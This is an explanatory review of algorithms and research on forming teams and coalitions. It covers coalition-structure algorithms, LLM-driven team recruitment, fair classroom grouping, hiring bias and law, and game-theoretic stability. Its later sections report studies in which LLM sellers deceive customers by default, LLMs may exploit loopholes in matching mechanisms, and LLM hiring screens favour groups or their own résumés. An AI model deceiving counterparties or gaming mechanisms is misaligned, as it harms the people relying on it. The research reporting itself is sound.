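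*Near-Optimal Coalition Structures in Polynomial Time* (2025) describes dynamic programming as essentially "all-or-nothing" because it has to process a large share of the possible groups before it produces a useful answer. An anytime algorithm instead maintains a complete division of the members into groups and improves it until time runs out.

In *Coalition structure generation with worst case guarantees*, Sandholm, Larson and colleagues (1999) asked how few ways of dividing agents into groups a program can check and still guarantee that its answer isn't terrible. Their algorithm first checks the division that keeps everyone together and every division into exactly two groups. With four agents, these are 8 of the 15 possible divisions.

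These eight divisions contain every possible group at least once. If no group has a negative value, then no group can be worth more than the best total among the eight. The best possible division has at most four groups, so it is worth at most four times that total. In the example, the best of the eight is worth 145, so the optimum is at most 580. Checking one more division, in which everyone works alone, halves this limit to 290.

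The actual result of 145 is only 5 below the optimum, which is much closer than these guarantees require. The guarantees also take a lot of computation. For n agents, the first stage examines 2ⁿ⁻¹ divisions, which is about half a million for 20 agents and too many to examine for 100. Sandholm and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee anything by examining fewer divisions, unless it has more information about the values.

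For larger problems, programs use heuristics, which usually find good answers but don't guarantee them. *A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2025) presents one, SALDAE, that can handle hundreds or thousands of agents. The fastest exact algorithm in the paper's comparison can handle only 30 to 40 agents.

SALDAE moves from one division to another by merging two groups or splitting one. A program that accepted only improvements could easily get stuck. Starting with all four agents together, it might move to {3} and {1, 2, 4}, worth 145. No single merge or split from there leads to a higher value, so it would never find the best division, {1}, {2} and {3, 4}, worth 150. SALDAE keeps other promising divisions on a list and returns to them. One of these is {1} and {2, 3, 4}, also worth 145, and splitting 2 from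 3 and 4 gives the best division. Whenever SALDAE finds a new best division, it also examines the divisions on a path between the old best and the new one.

The researchers tested SALDAE on randomly generated values. With up to 20 agents and one type of random values, it found the optimum in 91% of cases, while two earlier heuristics found it in 7% and 5%. They stopped each run when an exact algorithm would have finished, so the exact algorithm is still the better choice at this size. With hundreds of agents the optimum is unknown, so they could compare SALDAE only with other heuristics, and it did better in most of those comparisons.

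### Where the values come from

A thousand agents can form far more groups than anyone could list, so SALDAE can work at that scale only if a formula can compute the value of any group when needed. The methods for fewer agents also require known group values, which people rarely have in practice.

Some researchers fill the gap by assuming that a group is as good at each skill as its best member. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), six agents run by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 formed coalitions to answer questions. The researchers used this assumption to calculate each coalition's value from known profiles of its members' abilities. Real teams don't always perform this well. In *You're Hired*, four models that revised a shared draft scored five points below the best single model.

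Another option is to estimate coalitions' values from experience. *Sparse Probabilistic Coalition Structure Generation* (2026) treats a coalition's value as uncertain rather than known. Estimates could also come from Liemhetcharat and Veloso's synergy graph or, for AI models that only vote, from the measures of complementarity.

Small errors in the estimates can change the answer. In the four-agent example, if the true value of {3, 4} is 74 rather than 80, the chosen division is worth only 144, while four others are worth 145 each. Such errors are common because a program that looks for the highest total tends to pick groups whose values it has overestimated. If the estimates are rough, it makes more sense to find several good divisions quickly and try them out than to spend a day finding the exact optimum.

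### Recruitment by a language model

A language model can choose a team without any numbers, by reading descriptions of the task and the candidates. Cao, He and colleagues (2026), in *EvoTeam*, built a system that does this and learns from the results. It keeps a library of teams, each with a description of the work it suits, a list of possible members, and its own rules for working together. For each task, the system goes through these steps:

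1. A language model looks in the library for a team that suits the task.
2. If it finds none, another model creates a new team from the full pool of agents.
3. A model called the Chairman recruits the members that this task needs from the team's list, divides the task and assigns the parts.
4. The agents do the work, using the team's rules to decide what to pass on and to whom.
5. Other models read the record of what happened. They can change the team's list of members, rewrite its rules, and revise the written procedures that each agent follows. A new team joins the library only if its way of dividing the work looks reusable.

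The same team can do two tasks on different subjects if the tasks need a similar division of work. A team's rules stay with that team, but an agent takes its improved procedures to every team it joins.

The researchers tested EvoTeam on web research, long coding tasks, business software and software maintenance. They first let it learn from practice tasks, then froze it and gave it new ones. In one version of the experiment it learned each kind of task separately, and in another it learned from all of them in a shuffled sequence. The single agent and the plain team did no learning, so their scores are the same in both columns:

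| Average score out of 100 | Learned each kind separately | Learned all kinds together |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 47.10 | 47.10 |
| Plain team | 52.08 | 52.08 |
| Meta-Team | 58.30 | 55.55 |
| EvoTeam | 58.85 | 59.58 |

Meta-Team, an earlier system, also learns from its teams' experience, but it adjusts a shared team instead of keeping a library. When the systems learned each kind of task separately, EvoTeam led Meta-Team by only 0.55 points. EvoTeam was 5 points ahead on web research and almost 6 behind on business software, so the two were about equally good overall.

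The difference appeared when they learned from mixed tasks. Meta-Team got worse, while EvoTeam improved slightly and led on all six measures, by 4 points on average. Another system, Skill-MAS, fell from 49.17 to 41.30, well below the score of a single agent that had learned nothing. Mixing tasks isn't always harmful, since ReCreate, the only other system that learned from the mixed tasks, improved from 47.94 to 49.42. All the systems saw the tasks in the same shuffled order, and the gap might be different with another order.

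Cao, He and colleagues had seen the same harm in a preliminary study, in which Meta-Team did worse on a task if it had first learned from a different kind of task. The records suggest that it carried over rules that did not suit the new task. In one case, it had learned from diagnosis tasks that the agent reading the files should report its findings to the planner and then finish. That rule is sensible for diagnosis, but when the task was to write new code, it could end the work before anyone had written or tested anything.

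The researchers also removed parts of EvoTeam to see what each contributed. On web research, removing the rules lowered the score by 10 points, and removing the library of teams as well lowered it by another 6. On business software, the losses were 8.75 and 2.5 points. How the members worked together therefore mattered more than who they were. Without its rules, EvoTeam scored 67 on web research, while the plain team, whose members never changed, scored 72. So on that benchmark, choosing a team for each task wasn't enough to beat the plain team.

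EvoTeam had little to choose from, though, because in the main experiments every agent ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and differed only in its role and procedures. Yang and colleagues found that in voting teams, copies of one model with different roles often make much the same mistakes. A pool of different models might give the Chairman more useful choices, but these experiments didn't test that.

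The comparison also did not match the systems' compute. Every system had the same spending limit, $2.40 per task on most benchmarks, but a single agent may have spent much less. After mixed learning, EvoTeam cost less per task than Meta-Team on the two benchmarks where the researchers compared costs.

The library can work with a model other than the one that built it. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 77 on web research with teams and rules that EvoTeam had developed using DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, and 78 with those it had developed itself. A company could therefore keep its library when it changes models, though it should test the teams again.

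### Which method to use

The choice depends mainly on what information is available:

| Situation | Suitable method | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| One task with a clear list of skills | Greedy set cover | Who has which skill |
| The same, but members must get on well from the start | RarestFirst, or the version that minimises total link weight if extra members are expensive | Skills and a network of working relationships |
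| One team from a small pool of AI models | Score every possible team | Each model's results on the same tasks |
| Up to about 30 agents to divide into groups | Dynamic programming | A value for every group |
| Hundreds of agents to divide into groups | Merging and splitting, as in SALDAE | A formula for the value of any group |
| Varied tasks that arrive as written requests | Recruitment by a language model | Descriptions of the agents, and feedback on finished tasks |

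All of these methods assume that the members will go where the program puts them, which people and companies may refuse to do.

A manager can also combine methods. A program could use the list of skills and the network to narrow 5,000 employees to twenty, then compare all 1,140 possible trios by estimating more carefully how well each would work together. If a language model does the recruiting, the manager should also give some of the tasks to a fixed team, since EvoTeam's results show that the fixed team may perform better.

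## Choosing groups of people fairly

Dividing a class to maximize the teams' total value can be unfair to the students in a weak team. Some teachers in Spain already use a program with a different objective.

### Dividing a class into balanced teams

Andrejczuk, Bistaffa and colleagues (2019), in *Synergistic Team Composition*, define the Synergistic Team Composition Problem as dividing a class into teams of equal size, give or take one student, so that each team has the competences the task requires and a mix of personalities and genders. Teachers can form teams this way through a free website, Eduteams.

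Each team K has a value

s(K) = λ × proficiency + (1 − λ) × congeniality

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the importance of proficiency. The program looks for the division with the highest product of these values. Suppose one division has teams worth 0.9 and 0.3, and another has teams worth 0.6 and 0.5. The first has the higher sum (1.2 against 1.1), but the second has the higher product (0.30 against 0.27), so the program prefers the more equal teams.

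Proficiency measures how well the members' competences match the levels the teacher has set. The program divides responsibility for the competences among the members and penalises a student who falls short of the required level. It also penalises a student who exceeds it, because students with easy jobs may get bored.

Congeniality is the sum of four terms:

- the spread of the members' scores on a "sensing–intuition" scale, multiplied by their spread on a "thinking–feeling" scale
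- a bonus for having an extroverted, thinking and judging member
- a bonus for having an introvert
- a bonus for gender balance, proportional to sin(π × share of women), which is highest when half the members are women and zero when all or none are

The researchers wrote an exact algorithm, STCPSolver, which has three steps:

1. List every possible team of the right size and calculate its value.
2. Take the logarithm of each value, which turns the product into a sum.
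3. Use a standard integer programming solver to choose the teams with the highest total, with every student in exactly one team.

This works well for small teams, but 48 students can form more than 12 million teams of six, which was too many for the solver.

For larger teams, a heuristic called SynTeam starts by dividing the students into teams at random. It then repeatedly picks two teams and redistributes their members optimally. After several failures, it also tries swapping two students from different teams, and it stops after going long enough without an improvement.

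The researchers tested both algorithms on the profiles of 210 real students. SynTeam's divisions reached at least 95% of the best possible value when λ was 0.8, and at least 75% when λ was 0.2. The value is a product over all the teams, so small shortfalls in individual teams multiply into a larger one. In a class of 50 students working in pairs, a division at 75% would put each pair on average only about 1% below its value in the best division.

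### What the classroom data show

These tests measure how well the algorithms maximise the formula, not whether a high value makes a good team. The main evidence on that comes from an earlier paper, also called *Synergistic Team Composition* (2017). The researchers divided 48 students at a school near Barcelona into teams of three for a week-long project, using only the congeniality part of the formula. Tutors predicted how well each team would do, on a scale from 1 to 10.

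Afterwards, the researchers ranked the teams by their actual marks, by the tutors' predictions and by the formula with different weights. They compared the rankings using the Kendall tau distance, which is roughly the share of pairs of teams that two rankings put in a different order. The tutors' ranking was 0.28 from the ranking by actual marks, and a random ranking was 0.42 from it. The formula's ranking was closest, at 0.15, when proficiency had a weight of 0.8.

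The formula predicted the teams' marks better than the tutors did only when proficiency had a weight above 0.2. Congeniality alone, which the researchers had used to form the teams, did not beat the tutors' predictions. The proficiency scores came from the students' final marks in their school subjects, so the result mostly shows that students with good marks also get good marks on projects. The tutors may not have had those final marks when they made their predictions. The researchers also picked the best weight after seeing the results, which came from only 16 teams.

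The study did not compare these teams with teams formed in another way, so it can't show that the method improves anyone's work. Carles Sierra, one of the developers, claims in AIhub's *Team formation techniques in education* (2021) that teams formed by Eduteams perform "up to 25% better" than those created by teachers. The article doesn't name the study behind this figure, and "up to" suggests that this is the best result, not the average.

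A randomised experiment with a different tool found no benefit. In *Structure or Nurture?*, Hastings, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2018) studied 249 students in two computing courses. A program formed 28 teams using the instructors' criteria, and the researchers formed 27 at random. The program's teams fitted the criteria better, but the two kinds of team did not differ significantly in project marks, satisfaction or any other measure.

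The researchers told all the students that the tool had formed their teams. They suggest that this made everyone expect their team to do well, which may matter as much as the criteria. With only 55 teams, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

The latest account of Eduteams is more cautious than the 25% claim. In *EDUTEAMS*, Vendrell and Sierra (2025) report that teachers and students in vocational training saw better cooperation and results, but this study had no experimental comparison. They also cite an experiment by Georgara and colleagues with 96 young people from 16 countries, in which teams formed by a related algorithm, Edu2Com, cooperated better and shared the work more evenly than random teams. They accept that most of the evidence comes from pilots and call for controlled studies. They planned a large trial in Catalonia for 2026.

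### Is the personality test valid?

The original personality test has 20 questions, five for each of four scales: sensing–intuition, thinking–feeling, extroversion–introversion and perception–judgment. It is related to the Myers-Briggs test but shorter, and it gives each person a score from −1 to 1 on each scale instead of a type. This is an improvement because the scores distinguish slight preferences from strong ones, but they don't show that the preferences matter for teamwork.

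For that, the developers rely on Douglass Wilde of Stanford University, who devised the method. The share of Stanford teams winning prizes from the Lincoln Foundation tripled within a decade of the method's introduction. But there was no comparison group, and much else can change at a university in ten years. Weidmann and Deming found that people who consistently improve their teams don't share a particular personality. Mixing personalities could still help, but their finding is a reason to ask for direct evidence.

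The formula has also not always matched its description. The 2017 paper and *Heterogeneous Teams for Homogeneous Performance* (Andrejczuk, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2018) describe a judging person as having a negative score on the last scale, but their formulas reward a positive one. Taken literally, they give the bonus to the opposite personality. The 2019 paper uses a positive score in both the description and the formula. Anyone reusing the formula should check which way the questionnaire is scored.

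Sanchez-Anguix, Alberola and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing computational algorithms for team formation in the classroom*, tested a different formula that also mixes Myers-Briggs types. They compared it with one that mixes the nine Belbin roles, such as coordinator and implementer. They collected 175 questionnaires from tourism students in Valencia over five academic years.

| Share of positive answers | Myers-Briggs teams | Belbin teams |
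|---|---|---|
| Good experience in the team | 78.7% | 66.9% |
| Would work with a teammate again | 87.8% | 76.1% |
| Satisfied with the project | 86.3% | 85.3% |

The Myers-Briggs teams were happier, but both sets of teams were about equally satisfied with their work. The study had no randomly formed teams for comparison, so it can't show that either test is better than no test. Lecturers also reported that students complained more about the program's teams than about teams they had chosen themselves, especially when the program put ambitious students with classmates they considered weak.

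Eduteams has since changed its questionnaire. Vendrell and Sierra describe a new one made for the website, with items on openness, planning and emotional expression, so earlier results may not apply to it. The website measures competences with a questionnaire based on Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences, which Vendrell and Sierra acknowledge lacks statistical support but defend as useful for teaching.

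### Study groups that leave nobody isolated

Balancing every team by gender can have the unwelcome effect of leaving a woman as the only one in her team. Suppose a class of eight has two women and the teacher wants two teams of four. The gender terms (before weighting) add up to 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.42 if each team has one woman, and to 1 + 0 = 1 if both women are in the same team. The formula therefore favours separating the women, unless the other terms outweigh this.

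Kohli, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Inclusive Study Group Formation At Scale*, tried to avoid placing a student in a group as the only member of their gender or race. They cite research on the bias and pressure that people can face in that position. Their system formed study groups for an online engineering course with more than 1,000 students at the University of California, Berkeley. Students could ask for a group, find their own or work alone, and their grades didn't depend on joining one.

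The program first sorted students by time zone, free time, year and courses, then formed groups, mostly of four to six. Next it found students who were the only person of their gender or race in their group, paired them with others of the same gender and race, and merged the pairs into new groups. In weeks 5 and 9, students could ask for a different group.

Pairing works best in large classes. If 1% of students are Black, a course of 1,000 has ten Black students, who can form five pairs, but a course of 100 has only one Black student, who can't be paired. Pairing also leaves more groups with no Black students, so the teacher has to decide whether spreading students out or preventing isolation matters more.

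The program had been asked for a group by 334 of the 477 students who agreed to take part in the research. About three quarters of these 334 felt comfortable asking questions in their group, compared with 93% of students who had found their own group, often with people they already knew. Experiences did not differ significantly by gender, or between Black or Hispanic students and other students. All six Black students who had used the program responded positively, but six is too few to conclude much about Black students' experiences.

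Hispanic students asked for a new group more often than others (48% versus 28%), which suggests their first groups worked less well. Women were more likely than men to ask the program for a group (74% versus 68%), but the difference is within the margin of error.

Joining a study group was not associated with better exam results. Students who felt comfortable in their group did score higher on the final exam (72.2% against 66.1%), though confident students may be both more comfortable and better prepared. The researchers had no control group because they considered it unethical to refuse anyone a study group.

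### How bias enters

When a class is divided into groups, every student gets a place, whereas an employer turns some people away. A program trained on an employer's past decisions also learns the biases in them. Saxena relies on several studies of how employers choose people.

In 2012 Lauren Rivera studied hiring at elite law firms, investment banks and consultancies. Employers preferred candidates who shared their leisure interests, and often gave this more weight than concerns about productivity. Since many of these interests were expensive, applicants from poorer families were at a disadvantage.

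In a field experiment published in 2009, Devah Pager, Bart Bonikowski and Bruce Western sent matched applicants with equivalent résumés to apply for hundreds of entry-level jobs. Black applicants were half as likely as white applicants to get a callback or a job offer. Black and Latino applicants with no criminal record did about as well as white applicants with one.

Deleting race from the data would not stop a program from copying such decisions. Hobbies, addresses and universities can reveal much of the same information, and if the firm has favoured golfers, the program will rate golfers more highly.

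Programs that recommend whole teams have a similar problem. Saeedi, Wong and Fani explain in *Collaborative Team Recommendation for Skilled Users* that the records used to train these programs often leave out failed teams. Many programs therefore count every recorded team as a success and every untried combination as a failure. If managers rarely put women on engineering teams, the program learns to count most engineering teams that include women as failures, although nobody has tried them.

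Large language models can screen applicants without any training on the employer's decisions, but they have their own biases, which don't always favour the same groups as human employers do. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models realistic details about the company and told them to be selective. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates. Instructions to avoid bias, which had worked in simpler tests, no longer removed it.

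*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that AI models prefer résumés they have written. In simulated hiring, applicants who wrote their résumés with the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. An employer that checks only for race and gender bias would miss this preference.

### The outcomes nobody sees

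Collecting more data on employees doesn't solve the problem, because an employer never finds out how the people it rejected would have done. Suppose a company receives 200 applications, half from people with backgrounds similar to its managers' and half from others:

| | Similar background | Other background |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 100 | 100 |
| Hired | 50 | 10 |
| Hired and did well | 40 | 9 |
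| Rejected, outcome unknown | 50 | 90 |

If a program counts every rejection as a failure, it estimates that 40% of the first group and 9% of the second are suitable. If it learns only from the people hired, the estimates are 80% and 90%, which reverses the order. Neither conclusion is justified. The managers may have hired only outstanding people from the second group, in which case the people they rejected would do worse. The true share of suitable people could be anywhere from 40% to 90% in the first group and from 9% to 99% in the second.

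The company could learn more by using a lottery to hire a few of the people it would normally reject. If it hired ten of the 90 and six did well, its best estimate would be that 60% of the 90 would do well, with a 95% confidence interval from about 26% to 88%. That is still imprecise, and some of these hires would fail. The problem is harder for teams, because a person who does badly in one team might have done well in another.

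Selection decisions also affect who applies later. Saxena writes that selection "should be framed as a one-shot problem", but almost certainly meant "should not", having argued in the rest of the passage for considering these later effects.

Suppose a fifth of the people in the second group stop applying each year because so few of them get in. Applications fall from 100 to 80 and then 64. If the company still accepts 10%, it hires ten people, then eight, then about six, and anyone who checks only the acceptance rate will miss the decline.

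### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint on composition | No student is the only woman in a group | Unfairness that involves any other trait |
| Human review | A teacher adjusts the proposed teams | Good candidates whom the program has already removed |
| Audit | Someone compares the selection rates of different groups | People who no longer apply |
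| Appeal | A student asks for a new group | People who don't know that they were treated unfairly |

Human review is a weak safeguard if the reviewer trusts the program. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how simulated AI recommendations affected 528 people's choices of candidates. Participants chose candidates of different races equally often when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the AI favoured one race, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time. Reviewers should therefore form their own opinion before seeing the program's recommendations, and should also see some of the candidates it rejected.

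Appeals work best when the decision is easy to change. At Berkeley, 29% of students asked for a new group at least once, most of them because their first group didn't respond to messages. An employer that has already filled a job can't correct a mistake so easily.

A constraint can never raise the highest predicted value, because it only removes options. Suppose a program predicts that two student teams will be worth 0.7 each if each has one woman, and 0.75 and 0.6 if both women are on the same team. A rule against leaving a woman on a team with no other women lowers the product of the two values from 0.49 to 0.45, or by about 8%. Even if the predictions are right and this loss is real, the teacher may still prefer the rule, since the formula doesn't include how it feels to be the only woman on a team.

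But a constraint can improve the actual result if the predictions are wrong. Suppose a team of men needs one more member, and a program trained on managers' ratings predicts a score of 75 for Ben and 70 for Carla. The managers underrate women by 10 points, so Carla would actually score 80. A rule that the team must include a woman would select Carla, which lowers the predicted score by 5 points but raises the actual score by 5.

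In both cases, the constraint appears to lower performance. The manager can't tell from the predictions alone whether it does, and needs results that don't depend on the ratings used to train the program. Even a constraint that would help may be illegal, because US law generally forbids employers to choose workers by race or sex.

### The law on automated hiring

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they recruit or select workers, or if they allocate tasks according to workers' behaviour or personal traits. This could cover software that assigns employees to projects by personality. In education, the high-risk category includes systems that decide admissions, but the Act doesn't mention dividing a class into teams.

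Suppliers of high-risk systems must check their data for bias and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Employers must tell applicants when they use such a system, and applicants can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. EU data protection law already gives people the right to contest important decisions made entirely by a computer and to have a person review them.

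The United States has no equivalent federal law on AI, but its laws against discrimination apply to automated hiring too. New York City also requires a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools. Auditors divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. In the example of the 200 applicants, the result would be 10%/50% = 0.2. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

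The most closely watched US case concerns Workday, which sells hiring software to many large employers. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful job applications, alleging that its software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies this. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. If that theory succeeds, software suppliers could be liable as well as employers. In May 2025 the judge allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

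## Members with interests of their own

A program can find the most productive team and still fail to form it, because members may refuse to join or may leave for a better offer. Suppose three freelance designers, Ana, Ben and Carla, earn nothing alone because every client wants a team. Any two of them together earn £60 an hour, and all three together earn £72. A program that maximises the total would group all three and might pay them £24 each. But Ana and Ben could leave Carla out and earn £30 each.

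### The core and the Shapley value

A division of all the team's earnings among its members is in the core if no group of members could earn more by leaving together. This means every group C must receive at least v(C), the amount it could earn without the others.

Here each pair must receive at least £60. The three pairs' demands add up to £180, which counts each designer twice, so the team would have to earn at least £90. It earns only £72, so every division gives some pair a reason to leave, and the core is empty. The pairs aren't stable either. If Ana and Ben leave with £30 each, Carla can offer Ben £35 and keep £25. Ana, who now has nothing, can then offer Carla £30, and so on.

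Rahwan and colleagues point out that a division of value among the agents can be stable only if they are in the grouping with the highest total value. The designers show that this condition isn't enough to make the division stable.

The Shapley value divides the total among the members according to what each contributes. Each member's share is the average amount they add on joining, taken over every order in which the members could join one at a time. The first designer to join adds nothing, the second adds £60 and the third adds £12. Each designer comes first, second and third equally often, so each gets (0 + 60 + 12)/3 = £24.

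Unlike a division in the core, the Shapley value always exists. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that this is because the Shapley value measures each agent's average contribution, while the core depends on what each agent can insist on.

The Shapley value can be outside the core even when the core isn't empty. In an example from Airiau's *Lecture notes on Coalitional Games*, Ana and Ben can earn 90, Ana and Carla 80, Ben and Carla 70, and all three 120. Only one division keeps everyone in the team: 50 for Ana, 40 for Ben and 30 for Carla. If they earn nothing alone, their Shapley values are 45, 40 and 35. Ana and Ben would then get 85 together, but they could earn 90 by leaving Carla.

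*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) calculates Shapley values for pairs of language models. GPT-5 scored 0.932 alone, but its Shapley value in a team with a smaller model was only 0.668. If GPT-5's owner were paid according to these values, the owner would refuse to join. But such a loss is almost inevitable when the value is a test score, because a team can rarely score as much as the sum of its members' separate scores.

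### When members care only about their teammates

Students on a class project have no income to divide, but they care who is in their group. Game theorists call this a hedonic game, in which each agent ranks the groups it could belong to and cares only about which one it joins.

Suppose Ana would rather work with Ben than with Carla, Ben would rather work with Carla than with Ana, and Carla would rather work with Ana than with Ben. All three prefer any pair to working alone, and prefer working alone to a team of three. There are five possible arrangements:

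| Arrangement | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Everyone alone | Any two form a pair |
| Ana with Ben, Carla alone | Ben leaves Ana for Carla |
| Ben with Carla, Ana alone | Carla leaves Ben for Ana |
| Ana with Carla, Ben alone | Ana leaves Carla for Ben |
| All three together | Someone leaves to work alone |

No arrangement lasts, and a better search algorithm wouldn't help.

If members need the consent of those they leave behind, all three pairs become stable, because the person left behind would end up alone and would refuse. The drawback is that Ben has to stay with Ana even when he and Carla would both rather work together. Airiau mentions a milder restriction from football, where a player can move to another club but the old club may receive compensation.

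### Payments, contracts and the cost of leaving

Payments can also keep a team together if the members can pay in something everyone values. The designers can't solve their problem by dividing the £72 differently, but if a client added £18, each designer could get £30, and no pair could do better on its own.

An exit fee would cost the client nothing. If two designers leave a team that pays them £24 each, they gain £12 between them, so a fee of £6 each removes their reason to leave. But someone must be able to collect the fee, and people may hesitate to join a team that is expensive to leave.

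Binding agreements end the haggling, but the result can depend on who signs first. If Ana and Ben sign an agreement that pays them £30 each, they can still gain by admitting Carla, who adds £12 to the total. Carla has nobody else to work with, so she may have to accept £1. The best team forms, but the pay is very unequal. The agreement also needs a court or a program to enforce it.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested several such remedies on six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models played four games in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off than cooperation. In this table, 0 is the result if everyone acts selfishly and 100 the result if everyone cooperates:

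| Rule added to the game | Average result | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | |
| Players change partners but can see each partner's record | 23 to 32 | Records that follow each player |
| The same players meet repeatedly | 59 | No known last round |
| A mediator acts for any player who delegates to it | 70 | A trusted third party with a published plan |
| Players agree on payments that depend on their actions | 80 | Transferable payments and enforcement |

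In theory, each of these rules can support full cooperation, so the differences reflect how well the models used them. Because the researchers told every model to maximise its own points, the low score without any rule doesn't show that the models would be selfish without that instruction.

### Hidden skill

Contracts work only if someone can check what they promise, and an agent usually knows more about its own skill than the organiser does.

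Suppose a reliable agent does work worth £10 at a cost of £8, and an unreliable one does work worth £4 at a cost of £3. If both kinds are equally common and the organiser can't tell them apart, it will pay at most the average value, £7. Reliable agents lose money at that price, so they leave. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the slang term for bad used cars.

Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, argues that open networks of AI agents have the same problem. The common protocols let an agent advertise a skill but have no field for how often it succeeds. Mittal proposes four remedies: evidence that others can reproduce, test tasks with known answers, records of past work, and deposits that an agent loses if its work turns out to be wrong. Agents no longer profit from exaggerating once getting past these checks costs more than exaggerating earns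 them. The argument is theoretical, and the paper includes no experiment.

Test tasks have an advantage over penalties for lying because they can reveal when a language model gives an inaccurate estimate of its own ability, even when no one is lying. But a supplier can switch to a cheaper model after passing the test, so the organiser needs to repeat it.

Records of past work help only if buyers use them. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), language models played both sellers and customers. The sellers knew more than the customers and were dishonest by default. Widespread fraud went unpunished even over repeated rounds, because the customers mostly looked at prices. Prompting the sellers to care about others reduced the dishonesty.

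Organisers may also need to ask agents about their costs or preferences. Airiau reports a proof that in one task-allocation problem with private costs, no procedure can always find the best allocation while balancing its budget and leaving no agent worse off for taking part. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) warns that language models may exploit a loophole that most people would miss. A rule that always makes honesty the best strategy therefore matters more for AI agents than for people.

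### Hidden effort

Suppose an extra hour of Carla's work adds £24 to her three-person team's income and takes effort she values at £10. The hour is worthwhile for the team, but Carla receives only a third of the income, or £8, so she is better off not working it, which is known as free-riding. She would need at least 42% of the income for the hour to be worthwhile for her, and the team can't give all three members that much.

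The client could instead pay £72 if all three work the extra hour and nothing otherwise. Skipping the hour would then save Carla £10, but she would lose her £24 share. This works only if the client does keep the money when the team falls short, and if the team is unlikely to fall short through bad luck.

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, gave language models a similar choice. An agent could earn a small reward for itself, or give it up and pay a fee to discover a hazard facing a teammate. In one experiment, Malenfant fixed the teammate's behaviour and varied the agent's share of the team's reward. Three models switched to helping close to the share at which helping earned the agent more than not helping. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was just below this point and always helped when it was just above.

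Claude Fable 5 understood the payoffs and still helped in 97.9% of the cases where it lost by helping. It was much less generous in another experiment, where both agents were free to choose. It looked for the hazard 56% of the time when there was no fee, but only 6% of the time when the fee was 0.15, which was less than half the reward it could earn for itself. An organiser therefore can't assume that a model that behaves well in one setting will do so in another.

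Paying members for their own contributions would discourage free-riding if those contributions could be measured. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) bases payments between self-interested language models on the Shapley value, but notes that in long tasks an agent often can't see what its contribution will be worth. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) works out how strongly to link pay to results when a supplier secretly chooses which model to run and how many tokens to use. Its calibration used mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where results are easy to check.

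### How language models bargain

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* let six agents decide whether to change groups. The groups counted as stable when no agent stated a preference to move. They were stable in 41.8% of runs when the researchers simply asked for a preference, and in 73.2% when the prompt led the agents through the members' skills, the likely result and the effort of coordinating.

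But stable groups weren't necessarily good choices. By the study's own formula, each agent would have done best alone. For example, the first GPT-4 agent was worth about 0.57 alone, while its best pair was worth only about 0.19 per member. The 73.2% is evidence that the agents' stated preferences had settled, but not that they had found the groups that served them best. The models also date from 2024.

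In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), copies of one model represented three parties. One representative asked for a plan, another chose the one plan that would go to a vote, and all three voted on it. If the plan failed, everyone received a fallback payoff.

With GPT-4.1, majority voting passed 15 of 24 plans in games with conflicting interests, all at one party's expense. Requiring unanimity prevented this, but only two of 24 plans passed. A game from a later experiment with the open-weight model Qwen3-Next-80B shows how such deals can fail. The fallback was worth 41, 42 and 42 points to the three parties. The second party asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60, but the first proposed one worth 77, 33 and 71. The second vetoed it, and everyone got the fallback.

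In all 60 games, the party at risk asked for a plan that would benefit everyone, but only six games ended with one. When the proposer could see how many parties would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. That is no better than chance, since half the available plans benefited everyone.

People may also treat an AI negotiator worse than a human one. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people divided points in groups of three, where any two could make a deal. The screen labelled some players as AI, although all were human. In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less, mostly because they received less in the deals they joined. The gap was about the same when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person. Someone who sends an AI agent to negotiate could therefore earn less even if the agent bargains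 as well as they would.

### One agent each, or one for everyone

AI agents working for different people increasingly share a calendar, budget or code base. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested whether users do better with separate agents or one shared agent in *Worse Together*. They built 77 scenarios in four simulated settings and used up to five models. In every scenario the users' requests competed for something scarce, but a sensible compromise was possible.

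These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings. The separate agents could send one another messages.

| Setting | Measure | One shared agent | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget overnight | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Developers share test machines before a release | Value of the changes included, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% |
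| Urgent patients need appointments at a full clinic | Patient booked in time and the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a joint meal or trip. The shared agent followed one user's explicit request, such as ordering only a side dish, about twice as often as the separate agents did.

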